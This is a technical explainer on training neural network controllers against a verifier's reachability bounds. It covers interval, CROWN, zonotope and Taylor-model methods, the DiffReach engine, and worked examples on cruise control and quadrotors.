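# Training Neural Controllers with Differentiable Reachability and Verification Bounds

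## What is training against a verifier's bound?

A neural controller is a neural network that takes in the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs a command, such as how hard to brake. Engineers usually train these networks on simulated experience or by imitating an existing controller. Both methods can produce good average behavior, but neither guarantees anything about the worst case. A verifier is a program that can provide such a guarantee by computing mathematical bounds on everything the system could do under the controller and checking that those bounds exclude every dangerous state. Training against a verifier's bound includes the verifier's output in the loss function, the number that training minimizes, so the network learns to do its task and to behave in ways the verifier can prove safe.

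### The closed loop and its reachable set

A controller and the system it steers form a closed loop: each step's output is the next step's input. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ for the controller with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $f$ for the dynamics, the rule that turns a state and a command into the next state. Then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi_\theta(x_t)).$$

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) works through a small numerical example of adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed of 40. The state consists of the gap between the cars and the follower's speed, and the controller picks an acceleration every 0.1 time units. A run may start anywhere in the initial set, $X_0$, a rectangle of gaps from 122 to 124 and speeds from 48 to 52. The unsafe set, $U$, holds every state with a gap of 120 or less. In this reach-avoid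 task, the follower must enter a goal set (a gap of 145 to 155 at a speed close to 40) within a time limit without entering the unsafe set. If it starts at a gap of 122 and a speed of 52 and doesn't brake, it closes in by about 1.2 per control step and enters the unsafe set within two steps.

The reachable set $R_t$ contains all states the closed loop can be in at step $t$, from any allowed start:

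$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi_\theta(x)) : x \in R_t \,\}.$$

If disturbances act on the system, $R_{t+1}$ includes the states reached under every allowed disturbance. The controller is safe for $T$ steps exactly when none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_T$ intersects $U$.

Nobody can compute $R_t$ exactly in general. The problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) recall in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation $\hat R_t \supseteq R_t$, usually a box or other simple shape that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. This bound is sound, meaning that no allowed behavior of the modeled system can fall outside it. If $\hat R_t$ does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does $R_t$. The verified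 horizon is the number of steps for which this check succeeds from every state in $X_0$.

### What a failed proof leaves open

The bound can prove that the system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. When $\hat R_t$ intersects the unsafe set $U$, a real trajectory may enter $U$, or the intersection may contain only states the system can never reach.

A little notation helps here. Give each state a violation score $v(x)$ that is positive for every unsafe state and at most zero for states that are safely clear of $U$. In the cruise-control example, 120 minus the gap, plus a tiny margin, will do. The true worst case over all starts and all steps is

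$$V(\theta) = \max_{x_0 \in X_0,\; t \le T} v(x_t),$$

and the verifier reports some number $\bar V(\theta) \ge V(\theta)$. The difference $\bar V(\theta) - V(\theta)$ is the relaxation gap. If $\bar V$ is zero or below, the controller is safe. If it is positive, the excess may come from the controller, from the relaxation gap, or from both, and the number alone does not separate them. The gap also tends to grow with time, because the surplus states in one step's box go into the computation of the next.

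A verifier can return an inconclusive verdict on a controller that has a real flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two conventional controllers on cruise control, running each from 500 random starts. A linear quadratic regulator, a classical linear design, stayed safe in 73% of runs, and the verifier classed it as unsafe. A small network trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm stayed safe in 99.8% of runs, failing once in 500. The verifier returned "unknown" for this network because the computed reachable set grew too large after about ten steps.

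A controller may also fail verification because the bound is too conservative. In a second vehicle example from *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025), controllers steered a simple vehicle model from a small box around (0, 1) past two obstacles to a goal at (7, 7). One controller was affine (a linear function of the state plus a constant). All its sampled paths missed the obstacles, but its computed bounds overlapped one. Kresse and colleagues' navigation controller, Car2D, did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs but failed verification three steps in. They leave open whether the sampling missed a rare behavior or the bounds were too conservative.

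One response is to give the verifier more computation. The tool α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, first searches for a concrete counterexample, then computes a quick bound, and then splits the input set into smaller pieces and bounds each one. Splitting shrinks the relaxation gap but multiplies the work, and if time runs out before the tool reaches an answer, it returns "unknown". More computation therefore does not always make it possible to verify a controller that has already been trained. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle for systems with nonlinear dynamics.

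### Verifying during training instead of after it

For a long time, researchers trained a controller, tried to verify it, and, when verification failed, adjusted something and tried again. Wang and colleagues named this "design-then-verify" and criticized how many rounds it takes. More recently, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the same inefficient cycle of uncertified training, failed certification and retraining. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the process is slow because a failed certificate gives no clear guidance on how to change the controller.

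A gradient does give that guidance. In the alternative, "design-while-verify", the verifier runs inside the training loop. In each iteration of Chaudhury and colleagues' method, the program starts from $X_0$ and pushes a box through the controller and the dynamics $T$ times, using CROWN, a technique that carries linear bounds through each operation. It evaluates the loss on the resulting boxes, differentiates that loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, and takes a small gradient descent step. Then it checks whether the boxes meet the specification.

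Most objectives in this literature are variants of one formula:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}(\theta), \qquad \text{for instance } \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}(\theta) = \max(0, \bar V(\theta)).$$

The task loss measures nominal performance, which is how well the controller does its job without worst-case disturbances. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of that performance to trade for a better bound. Both terms vary considerably between papers. In Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, the first term is an ordinary safe reinforcement learning loss, and the second is zero only if the bounded sets do not intersect the unsafe set. Shen and Chou add a penalty on the total width of the reachable boxes to the prediction or tracking error. Chaudhury and colleagues use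 no separate reward, and measure even progress toward the goal as a distance from the centers of the bounded sets.

A verifier can guide training even if it provides no gradient. Wang and colleagues treated their verifier as a black box. They changed the weights slightly up and down, recomputed the reachable set each time, and estimated the gradient from the difference. On an oscillator benchmark with a controller of only two hidden neurons, each training step took about 86 to 115 seconds. When Chaudhury and colleagues reproduced that benchmark, training took 188 seconds with estimated gradients and 45 seconds with gradients computed by differentiating the bound directly.

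### Why an upper bound is worth minimizing

It may seem odd to train on a number everyone knows to be too pessimistic. Suppose a simulator runs the controller from a finite number of starts and records the worst violation it sees, $\underline V(\theta)$. The true worst case lies between the two estimates:

$$\underline V(\theta) \;\le\; V(\theta) \;\le\; \bar V(\theta).$$

Training can minimize either the lower bound $\underline V$ or the upper bound $\bar V$. Reducing $\underline V$ to zero does not prove safety, since a violation may lie between the samples. Reducing $\bar V$ to zero forces $V$ to be zero or below, so no start in $X_0$ leads the modeled system into the unsafe set within $T$ steps. The exact $V$ would be a better target, but computing it is typically intractable at scale, and the tools that can compute it are not differentiable. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers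 with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives these reasons for also replacing the exact value with an upper bound.

Kong and colleagues prove a result of this form for a related problem. They train a certificate, a function that must satisfy certain inequalities everywhere to guarantee a minimum probability of success for a randomly disturbed system. To compute the loss, they divide the whole domain into cells, bound the worst violation in each cell and add up these bounds. If the sum is zero, the inequalities hold everywhere, without any need for sampling. They also prove a partial converse, that for a certificate that satisfies the inequalities strictly, the loss tends to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds tighten consistently. Finer cells can therefore make the bounds less pessimistic, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension, and the method reached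 its practical limit at about five dimensions.

A zero proves safety for the entire initial set only if the bounds cover all of it. Some training runs compute bounds only on small boxes around sampled starts, with a fixed perturbation radius $\epsilon$ (the size of the uncertainty the controller must withstand), so a zero proves safety only for those boxes. Li and colleagues instead train on boxes that together fill the domain, and split any box whose bound does not cross zero.

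The total loss is no certificate either, because it combines safety terms with task terms that never reach zero. In a quadrotor experiment by Chaudhury and colleagues, training ended at a loss of 2,382, yet inspecting the bounded sets proved that none touched an obstacle. They also acknowledge that a weighted penalty doesn't strictly enforce safety, so training can settle on a controller that performs its task well but fails the safety specification. Any proof also applies only to the model, $f$. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, which a real robot may not follow exactly.

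A second reason to minimize the upper bound is that doing so can make the system easier to bound. Since $\bar V$ is the true worst case plus the relaxation gap, the optimizer can lower it by making the system safer or by tightening the relaxation. Chaudhury and colleagues isolated the second effect by training two controllers for the same vehicle, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on the volume of the bounds. The controllers' sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the computed bounds were much tighter for the one trained with the weight of 4. For the obstacle course described earlier, a neural controller trained this way reached the goal in 24 steps with every bounded set clear of both obstacles.

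The same mechanism can fail when the starting bound is too loose. Cruise control requires hard braking followed by acceleration, and a network that reacts this sharply produces large over-approximation errors. Wang and colleagues found that over a 75-step horizon, changing such a network's weights could leave the computed reachable set unchanged, which leaves no gradient for training. They avoided this by using a network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the rest.

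### Sampled penalties and repair

Penalty-based safe reinforcement learning uses similar vocabulary but differs from training against a verifier's bound. Usually set up as a constrained Markov decision process, it learns from reward and adds a weighted penalty for safety violations in sampled trajectories. In the notation above, it works on $\underline V$. Wu and colleagues train against both sampled violations and a verifier's bound, and their problem statement separates the two by labeling one constraint "empirically satisfied" and another "mathematically verified".

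Counterexample-guided training improves on the sampled penalty by searching for states that break the specification and training the network on them. The network still learns from individual points, though, and Chaudhury and colleagues object that it is unclear which points to sample and how many. Li and colleagues write that the method typically needs a specially designed initialization and may produce a network that is hard to verify. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, a model they trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

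Repair starts from a trained network. The procedure of Kresse and colleagues takes a failed proof, works backward from the dangerous state to an earlier moment when a different action would still have kept the system safe, and changes the controller only there. Their Car2D controller passed verification after 42 seconds of repair, which changed its actions in 39 small cells of the state space. They argue that retraining, by contrast, alters a controller globally and can introduce new failures. Their cruise-control results give the first claim some support, since supervised fine-tuning changed 97% of the controller while local repair changed about 8%. The method requires a controller that assigns one fixed action to each of finitely many cells, which an ordinary network does not do. Repair can also be combined with training. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) presents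 a repair method for unsafe controllers that can also run inside reinforcement learning.

Not all methods that train on bounds do so from the first step. Chaudhury and colleagues begin with random weights, but Wu and colleagues begin with a policy already trained by safe reinforcement learning. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* describes a controller that learns to stay close to a pretrained "anchor" while its bounds improve. In *Failing with Grace* (2021), the network first learns from data on safe robot trajectories. A warm start is attractive because early in training the reachable sets can be so large that the loss on them is badly conditioned. Shen and Chou address the same problem by starting with one-step predictions and lengthening the horizon as training proceeds.

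## How can a gradient pass through a reachable-set computation?

A verifier describes a reachable set with a list of numbers, such as the two ends of an interval, and updates them using sums, products, absolute values and maxima. The chain rule applies to all of these operations, so the software that differentiates a neural network's loss can also differentiate a bound. The loss only has to be a single number computed from the list, such as an interval's upper end minus its lower end, which Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) suggest in *immrax*.

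Getting a gradient is therefore easy, but whether following it improves the controller depends on how much information the stored numbers contain about where the uncertainty came from.

### Intervals

The cheapest representation keeps a lower and an upper number for each quantity. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train image classifiers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) treats the two kinds of layer in a typical network differently. An affine layer computes weighted sums plus constants, $y = Wx + d$. Here it is convenient to describe the input by a center $\mu$ and a radius $r$ instead of by two ends:

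$$\mu_y = W\mu + d, \qquad r_y = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. An input that can move by $r_j$ moves the $i$-th sum by up to $|W_{ij}|\, r_j$, and in the worst case all these movements push the same way. An activation layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, very often the ReLU, $\max(0, y)$. The ReLU never decreases, so it maps the lower end to the new lower end and the upper end to the new upper end:

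$$[\,\max(0, \mu_y - r_y),\; \max(0, \mu_y + r_y)\,].$$

If a neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs lie in $[1, 2]$, the interval for the difference has center 0 and radius $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The difference therefore lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the ReLU's output lies in $[0, 1]$. Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

The derivative of the radius is just as simple:

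$$\frac{\partial r_{y,i}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \operatorname{sign}(W_{ij})\, r_j.$$

The derivative is undefined only where a weight is exactly zero, and the ReLU's only where an endpoint of the interval is exactly zero. Training software substitutes a fixed value at these points, as it does in ordinary training. The formula also shows that increasing the magnitude of any weight widens the interval, so gradient descent on the width pulls every weight of the layer toward zero, regardless of how the rest of the system uses the output.

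### When the gradient has the wrong sign

In a closed loop, the controller's output is supposed to counteract the state. For example, suppose the state is a single number $x$, the controller outputs $u = -kx$ with gain $k = 0.5$, and the next state is $x + u$. Each step halves the state, so the interval $[1, 2]$ becomes exactly $[0.5, 1]$ after one step.

Interval arithmetic bounds the command first, which gives $u \in [-1, -0.5]$, and then adds:

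$$[1, 2] + [-1, -0.5] = [0, 1.5].$$

The upper end of 1.5 combines the state 2 with the command $-0.5$, which the controller issues only at state 1. This dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of $x$ in the calculation as unrelated.

For any $k$ between 0 and 1, the naive interval has width $1 + k$ and the true set has width $1 - k$, so their derivatives with respect to $k$ are $+1$ and $-1$. Gradient descent on the true width raises $k$ toward 1, where the controller moves every starting state to zero in one step, but gradient descent on the naive width lowers $k$ to 0, where the controller does nothing.

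Repeating the step makes this worse, because each step multiplies the naive width by 1.5 and the true width by 0.5. After ten steps the naive width is about 57.7 and the true width about 0.001. The derivatives are then about $+384$ and $-0.02$, so the misleading gradient is nearly 20,000 times larger than the correct one. A task loss that rewards bringing the state to zero would be unlikely to outweigh it.

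The same thing happens in higher dimensions. For linear dynamics $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ with the controller $u_t = Kx_t$, the two ways of computing the next radius are

$$r_{t+1} = (|A| + |B|\,|K|)\, r_t \quad \text{(naive)}, \qquad r_{t+1} = |A + BK|\, r_t \quad \text{(dependence kept)}.$$

A stabilizing controller works by making $BK$ cancel part of $A$. The naive formula takes absolute values before combining the two terms, so they can't cancel.

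Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, criticized earlier methods for this because no ordinary controller would apply both of its extreme commands at every state. A tighter bound on the network is not enough to fix this. In the example above, the command range $[-1, -0.5]$ is already exact, and all of the error comes from adding it to the state. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes a baseline that bounds the controller with CROWN and then allows any command in the resulting range at any state. It was among the loosest methods compared.

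The remedy is to bound the command by functions of the state instead of by constants. For the linear controller, the lower and upper functions are the same, $-kx \le u \le -kx$. The program adds $x$ to get $(1-k)x$ and only then substitutes the range $[1, 2]$ for $x$. This gives the true set, $[0.5, 1]$, and the correct derivative of its width with respect to $k$, $-1$. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) applies this remedy to nonlinear systems in continuous time, combining affine bounds on the network with bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics.

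### CROWN's linear bounds

A neural controller is nonlinear, so its lower and upper functions no longer coincide. CROWN finds such functions for a whole network by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for classifiers.

Say a neuron's input $y$ lies in $[a, b]$. If $a \ge 0$ the ReLU returns $y$, and if $b \le 0$ it returns 0, so in both cases a line describes it exactly. If zero lies strictly inside the range, the neuron is unstable, and the program uses

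$$\alpha y \;\le\; \max(0, y) \;\le\; \frac{b}{b-a}\,(y - a), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope $\alpha$ in the allowed range gives a sound bound.

The program then works backward from the quantity being bounded. Consider a controller that pushes the state down only when it is positive, so that the next state is $x - k\max(0, x)$, with $x \in [-1, 2]$ and $k$ between 0 and 1. Because the ReLU has a negative coefficient here, an upper bound on the next state uses the ReLU's lower line, which gives $(1 - k\alpha)x$, and a lower bound uses the upper line, which gives $x - \tfrac{2k}{3}(x + 1)$. Both are linear in $x$, and a linear function reaches its extremes over a box at the corners. In a deep network the program repeats this layer by layer. It chooses each neuron's line by the sign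 of its current coefficient, multiplies the resulting coefficients by the layer's weight matrix, and continues until it reaches the input. If the final coefficients are $\Lambda$ and the input box has center $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, the upper bound is $\Lambda x_0 + \epsilon \lVert \Lambda \rVert_1$ plus a constant, where $\lVert \Lambda \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

In this small system the choice of lines changes the gradient as well as the width:

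| Bound on the next state | Range at $k = 0.5$ | Width | Derivative in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $[-2, 2]$ | $3 + 2k$ | $+2$ |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 0$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $3$ | $0$ |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 2/3$ (parallel lines) | $[-1, 1.33]$ | $3 - 4k/3$ | $-4/3$ |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 1$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $3 - 2k$ | $-2$ |
| True set | $[-1, 1]$ | $3 - 2k$ | $-2$ |

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is sound and tighter than the interval, but training on it would not change $k$. So a tighter bound does not always give a better gradient, although here the two improve together. The freedom to choose $\alpha$ for each neuron was the main advance over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the two lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues credit this freedom for most of their gain of up to 26% in the size of the perturbation they could certify.

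Every step of the procedure is a matrix product, a split by sign or a ratio such as $b/(b-a)$, and all of these have derivatives almost everywhere. A neuron's range $[a, b]$ also depends on the weights of earlier layers, because the program finds it by running the same backward procedure up to that neuron, so the gradient flows through that calculation too. The points without derivatives are those where a neuron's range just touches zero or a coefficient changes sign, and the bound jumps at some of them. If a program sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 depending on where $[a, b]$ lies, a small change in the weights can switch $\alpha$, which in the example would make the upper end jump between 2 and 1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

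Li and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in ordinary training, because both work backward through the same graph of operations and take a similar amount of time. They also extend the procedure beyond networks by bounding a product $xy$ with two planes from below and two from above, and a sine with tangents and chords. The dynamics of a vehicle or a pendulum can then be part of the same graph as the controller, and the backward pass goes through both without first reducing the controller's command to a range.

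### Zonotopes

A zonotope carries similar information forward instead of backward. It consists of a center $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns, the generators, are directions in which the set extends:

$$Z = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; \beta_i \in [-1, 1] \,\}.$$

An affine layer maps the zonotope exactly, to one with center $Wc + d$ and generators $WG$. In the linear example, the initial set is $x = 1.5 + 0.5\beta$ and the command is $u = -0.75 - 0.25\beta$. Because both use the same $\beta$, their sum is $0.75 + 0.25\beta$, which is again the true set $[0.5, 1]$. The shared $\beta$ preserves the dependence of $u$ on $x$, as the linear function of $x$ does in CROWN.

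Nonlinear layers need an approximation because, as *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, the image of a zonotope under a ReLU is generally not a zonotope. For an unstable neuron, a common choice is the band between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda = b/(b-a)$. The program multiplies the neuron's center and generators by $\lambda$, shifts the center by $-\lambda a/2$, and adds a new generator of length $-\lambda a/2$ to cover the height of the band. For $x \in [-1, 2]$ this gives $\tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3} \pm \tfrac{1}{3}$, the parallel-line row of the table.

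The program computes a bounding box by summing absolute values, so the $i$-th coordinate lies within $\sum_j |G_{ij}|$ of its center. The box's width therefore has a derivative wherever no entry of $G$ is zero. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) propagate many sets at once on a GPU. They also replace the single gradient with a set of gradients, one for each possible output. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies these gradient sets to controllers.

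The set's representation grows over time because each unstable neuron adds a generator. A controller with 70 hidden neurons could add 3,500 generators over 50 time steps unless the program merges some and accepts a looser set. Exact representations grow too. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add on/off variables to describe a ReLU exactly. Their complexity rises with the total number of unstable neurons across all time steps, so the method caps how many neurons it treats exactly and relaxes the rest.

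### Continuous time

Most physical models specify a rate of change, $\dot x = f(x, u)$, instead of a next state, so a sound bound must cover every moment between control updates, not only the update times.

One approach applies intervals to the rate of change. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) replaces a system of $n$ states with an embedding system of $2n$ states, which are the lower and upper ends of a box along each coordinate. Each lower end moves at the lowest rate possible for any state on its face of the box, and each upper end at the highest rate possible on its face. One simulated trajectory of the embedding system then encloses every trajectory of the original system that starts in the box.

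The toolbox immrax implements this in JAX, a framework that compiles numerical Python functions, runs them on GPUs and differentiates them. A user writes the dynamics as ordinary code, and immrax generates a function that bounds them. The simplest version replaces each operation with its interval counterpart, so it suffers from the dependency problem. Another version bounds the matrix of derivatives $J$ and uses

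$$f(x) \in f(\mathring x) + J\,([\underline x, \overline x] - \mathring x)$$

for some reference point $\mathring x$ in the box. For a closed loop this adds the controller's derivative to that of the dynamics before any interval multiplication, so the cancellation between $A$ and $BK$ survives. It is not always the better choice. On a small test function with no controller, the simple version returned the range $[0, 0.04]$ for the first output and the derivative-based version returned $[-0.08, 0.08]$.

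Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the gradients on a pendulum that had to swing up to within five degrees of vertical even if the applied torque differed from the commanded torque by up to 2%. An optimizer used derivatives of the box's ends to adjust a sequence of torques and a feedback gain, with the box's squared width as part of the objective. After 148 seconds of setup and compilation, it took 2.6 seconds to find a solution that met the constraints to within about 0.00014. This is good evidence that the derivatives are usable, but the test involved only two states and a linear feedback law rather than a neural controller. The tool also doesn't account for rounding errors, so its bounds are not rigorous to the last digit.

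Taylor models keep more information than a box. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. To build one for a short time step of length $h$, the program uses Picard iteration, which rewrites the differential equation as an integral and repeatedly substitutes the current guess into it:

$$g_{j+1}(x_0, \tau) = x_0 + \int_0^\tau f(g_j(x_0, s))\, ds.$$

For $\dot x = -x$ with $x_0 \in [1, 2]$ and $h = 0.1$, the initial guess $g_0 = x_0$ gives $g_1 = x_0(1 - \tau)$. This polynomial is approximate, so the program picks a trial error interval, say $I_0 = [-0.02, 0.02]$, and substitutes the polynomial plus the interval into the integral. The result is the same polynomial plus a new error, $x_0\tau^2/2 - \tau I_0$, which lies in $[-0.002, 0.012]$. Since the new interval fits inside the old one, the true solution must stay within the polynomial plus the new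 interval, by a fixed-point argument. At the end of the step, the state lies in $0.9x_0 + [-0.002, 0.012]$, or $[0.898, 1.812]$ over all $x_0$. The exact range is about $[0.905, 1.810]$.

If the new interval does not fit inside the guess, the program enlarges the guess and tries again. In this example no guess works once the step is one time unit or longer, so long steps can leave the program without a finite bound. The program computes the coefficients and the error interval using sums, products and integrals of polynomials, which are all differentiable. The containment check returns yes or no, so it has no useful derivative. It only determines how many rounds the program runs, and the gradient passes through those rounds.

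### One step at a time or the whole loop at once

All of these methods apply to a single time step, and a program can chain the steps in two ways. It can compute a box for step 1, use that box as the input for step 2, and so on. It can also unroll the loop into one graph and bound step $t$ directly as a function of the initial state. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, call the first calculation concrete and the second symbolic.

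The one-step method loses accuracy each time it draws a new box, even if the bound within each step is perfect. This loss is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a system rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, starting from a square with half-width 1. After one step the true set is a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width 1.41. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners outside the diamond. After eight steps, the true set is back to the original square, but the chained boxes have grown to a half-width of 16. Linear bounds over the unrolled loop avoid this effect because the program draws only one box, at the end.

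Unrolling takes time and memory. To bound 52 steps one by one, a program analyzes 52 copies of the closed loop. If it bounds each step directly from the initial set, it analyzes 1 copy for the first step, 2 for the second, and so on, for a total of 1,378, not counting the extra passes that find each neuron's range. Rober and How measured the difference on two trained ReLU controllers. One steered a double integrator, a simple model of position and velocity, for 30 steps, and the other drove a ground robot past two obstacles for 52 steps.

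| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, initial set split into pieces | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Fully unrolled | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Unrolled on a fixed schedule | 1.8 s, not verified | 9.7 s, not verified |
| Unrolled only where a box touches an unsafe region | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the robot, the split version needed 648 pieces and all 32 gigabytes of the machine's memory. The unrolled version produced equally tight sets but ran out of memory after 40 steps and 390 seconds. The last row shows CARV, Rober and How's own method, which calculates quick boxes until one overlaps an unsafe region and then recalculates that box from an earlier step. On the robot, the first overlap came at step 35. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) also mixes quick and unrolled steps, inserting a tighter set after a given number of boxes.

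These timings are for checking a finished controller once. Training repeats the calculation at every weight update, and differentiating it usually requires storing intermediate results from the forward pass. The added time and memory make full unrolling difficult for long tasks.

### The DiffReach engine

DiffReach, the engine that Shen and Chou presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, computes reachable sets one step at a time, but passes a Taylor model from step to step instead of a box. Like immrax, it runs in JAX, so it can bound many sets in parallel and differentiate the results.

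Classical Taylor models suit GPUs badly. The number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the number of variables, and it changes during the calculation, whereas GPUs work best on arrays of fixed size. A full cubic polynomial in 13 variables (a quadrotor's 12 states plus time) has 560 terms for each state. DiffReach restricts the polynomial to

$$F(z) = c + Az + I \qquad \text{or} \qquad F(z) = c + Az + B\tau z + I,$$

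where $z$ holds the normalized uncertain variables and time, $\tau$ is time within the step and $I$ is the error interval. The linear version needs 14 coefficients per state in the quadrotor case. The matrix $A$ records how the states depend on one another, and the optional term $B\tau z$ adds a limited amount of curvature. Everything else goes into $I$. Storage grows with the square of the number of states.

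A linear Taylor model is equivalent to a pair of parallel linear bounds, with $I$ as the gap between them. CROWN's lower and upper bounds normally have different slopes, so Shen and Chou force them to have the same slope. The controller's output is then another linear Taylor model, which can go directly into the dynamics. Fast-Lin has the same restriction, and it makes the bounds somewhat looser. In the table of ReLU bounds above, parallel lines give a width of 2.33 at $k = 0.5$, compared with 2 for the best choice of $\alpha$.

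CROWN takes a box as input, but here it receives $c + Az + r$, with the error $r$ in $I$. The engine therefore treats this expression as an extra affine layer in front of the controller. The inputs to that layer, $z$ and $r$, both lie in boxes. After CROWN runs, the engine keeps the part that depends on $z$ as the new linear term and turns the part that depends on $r$ into an interval.

For a system in continuous time the engine alternates between two operations:

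1. At each control update, it bounds the controller's command with CROWN, as a linear function of $z$.
2. It holds that command constant, as a digital controller would, by adding it to the state with a rate of change of zero. It then advances the dynamics through several short Picard steps until the next update.

In the linear example, this preserves the command's dependence on the state. Let $\dot x = u$ and hold each command for one time unit, so that the next state is again $x + u$. With $x = 1.5 + 0.5z$, the first operation returns $u = -0.75 - 0.25z$, and the second returns $0.75 + 0.25z$, the true set. If the first operation returned only the interval $[-1, -0.5]$, the result would again be $[0, 1.5]$, with the same misleading gradient. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combine Taylor models with CROWN typically convert to intervals when passing between the two. Discrete-time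 models need no Picard steps, and CROWN bounds the one-step map directly.

### Speed and tightness

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN on a discrete-time neural model of the dynamics, over 10 steps from 128 random initial sets. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, but its sets were slightly looser, which they attribute to CROWN propagating bounds jointly across time steps. The network had random weights, so the comparison mostly measures speed, and the difference in tightness could be larger or smaller for a trained model. The speedup matters a great deal because training repeats the calculation thousands of times.

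In a comparison on a continuous-time quadrotor model, immrax was slightly faster but produced much looser sets. In up to 95% of cases, its sets grew until the numbers overflowed and the reported volume was infinite. Dividing each initial set into 64 pieces still left the bounds very conservative. The average volumes leave out the infinite cases, so they understate immrax's disadvantage. For training, an infinite bound is worse than a loose one because it provides no usable gradient. immrax's own pendulum and vehicle examples produced finite and useful bounds, so this result doesn't show that interval methods fail in general. immrax is also fast enough that splitting is often practical. On a vehicle with a neural controller, it bounded 1,296 pieces in 0.2 seconds on a GPU, compared with 11.1 seconds on a CPU.

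Splitting also helps DiffReach. In one test, dividing the initial set into eight pieces cut the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the runtime from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty iterations of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test had 72 state variables. Six quadrotors flew in different directions while spring-like forces pulled them toward the center of the group, and the engine bounded 100 steps of 0.02 time units each. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, the bounds were on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples can miss extreme behavior, so the bounds probably exceed the true reachable set by somewhat less than that.

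A robot arm with ten joints was harder to bound tightly, although it has only 40 state variables. The bounds on its tip position were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled range in the two directions. Using 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 but increased the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The arm's tip position depends on sines and cosines of all the joint angles, while the quadrotors interact only through weak, simple forces. The number of states mainly determines how much memory the engine needs, and the way the states interact has more influence on how tight the bounds are.

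## Which ideas come from certified training of classifiers?

Researchers first trained networks on a verifier's bounds to protect image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and a search for such changes can miss them. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a network still recognized a handwritten "eight" after an attack with 200 search steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found an equally small change that made the network classify it as a "two". Certified training replaces the search with a sound bound over every image within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$.

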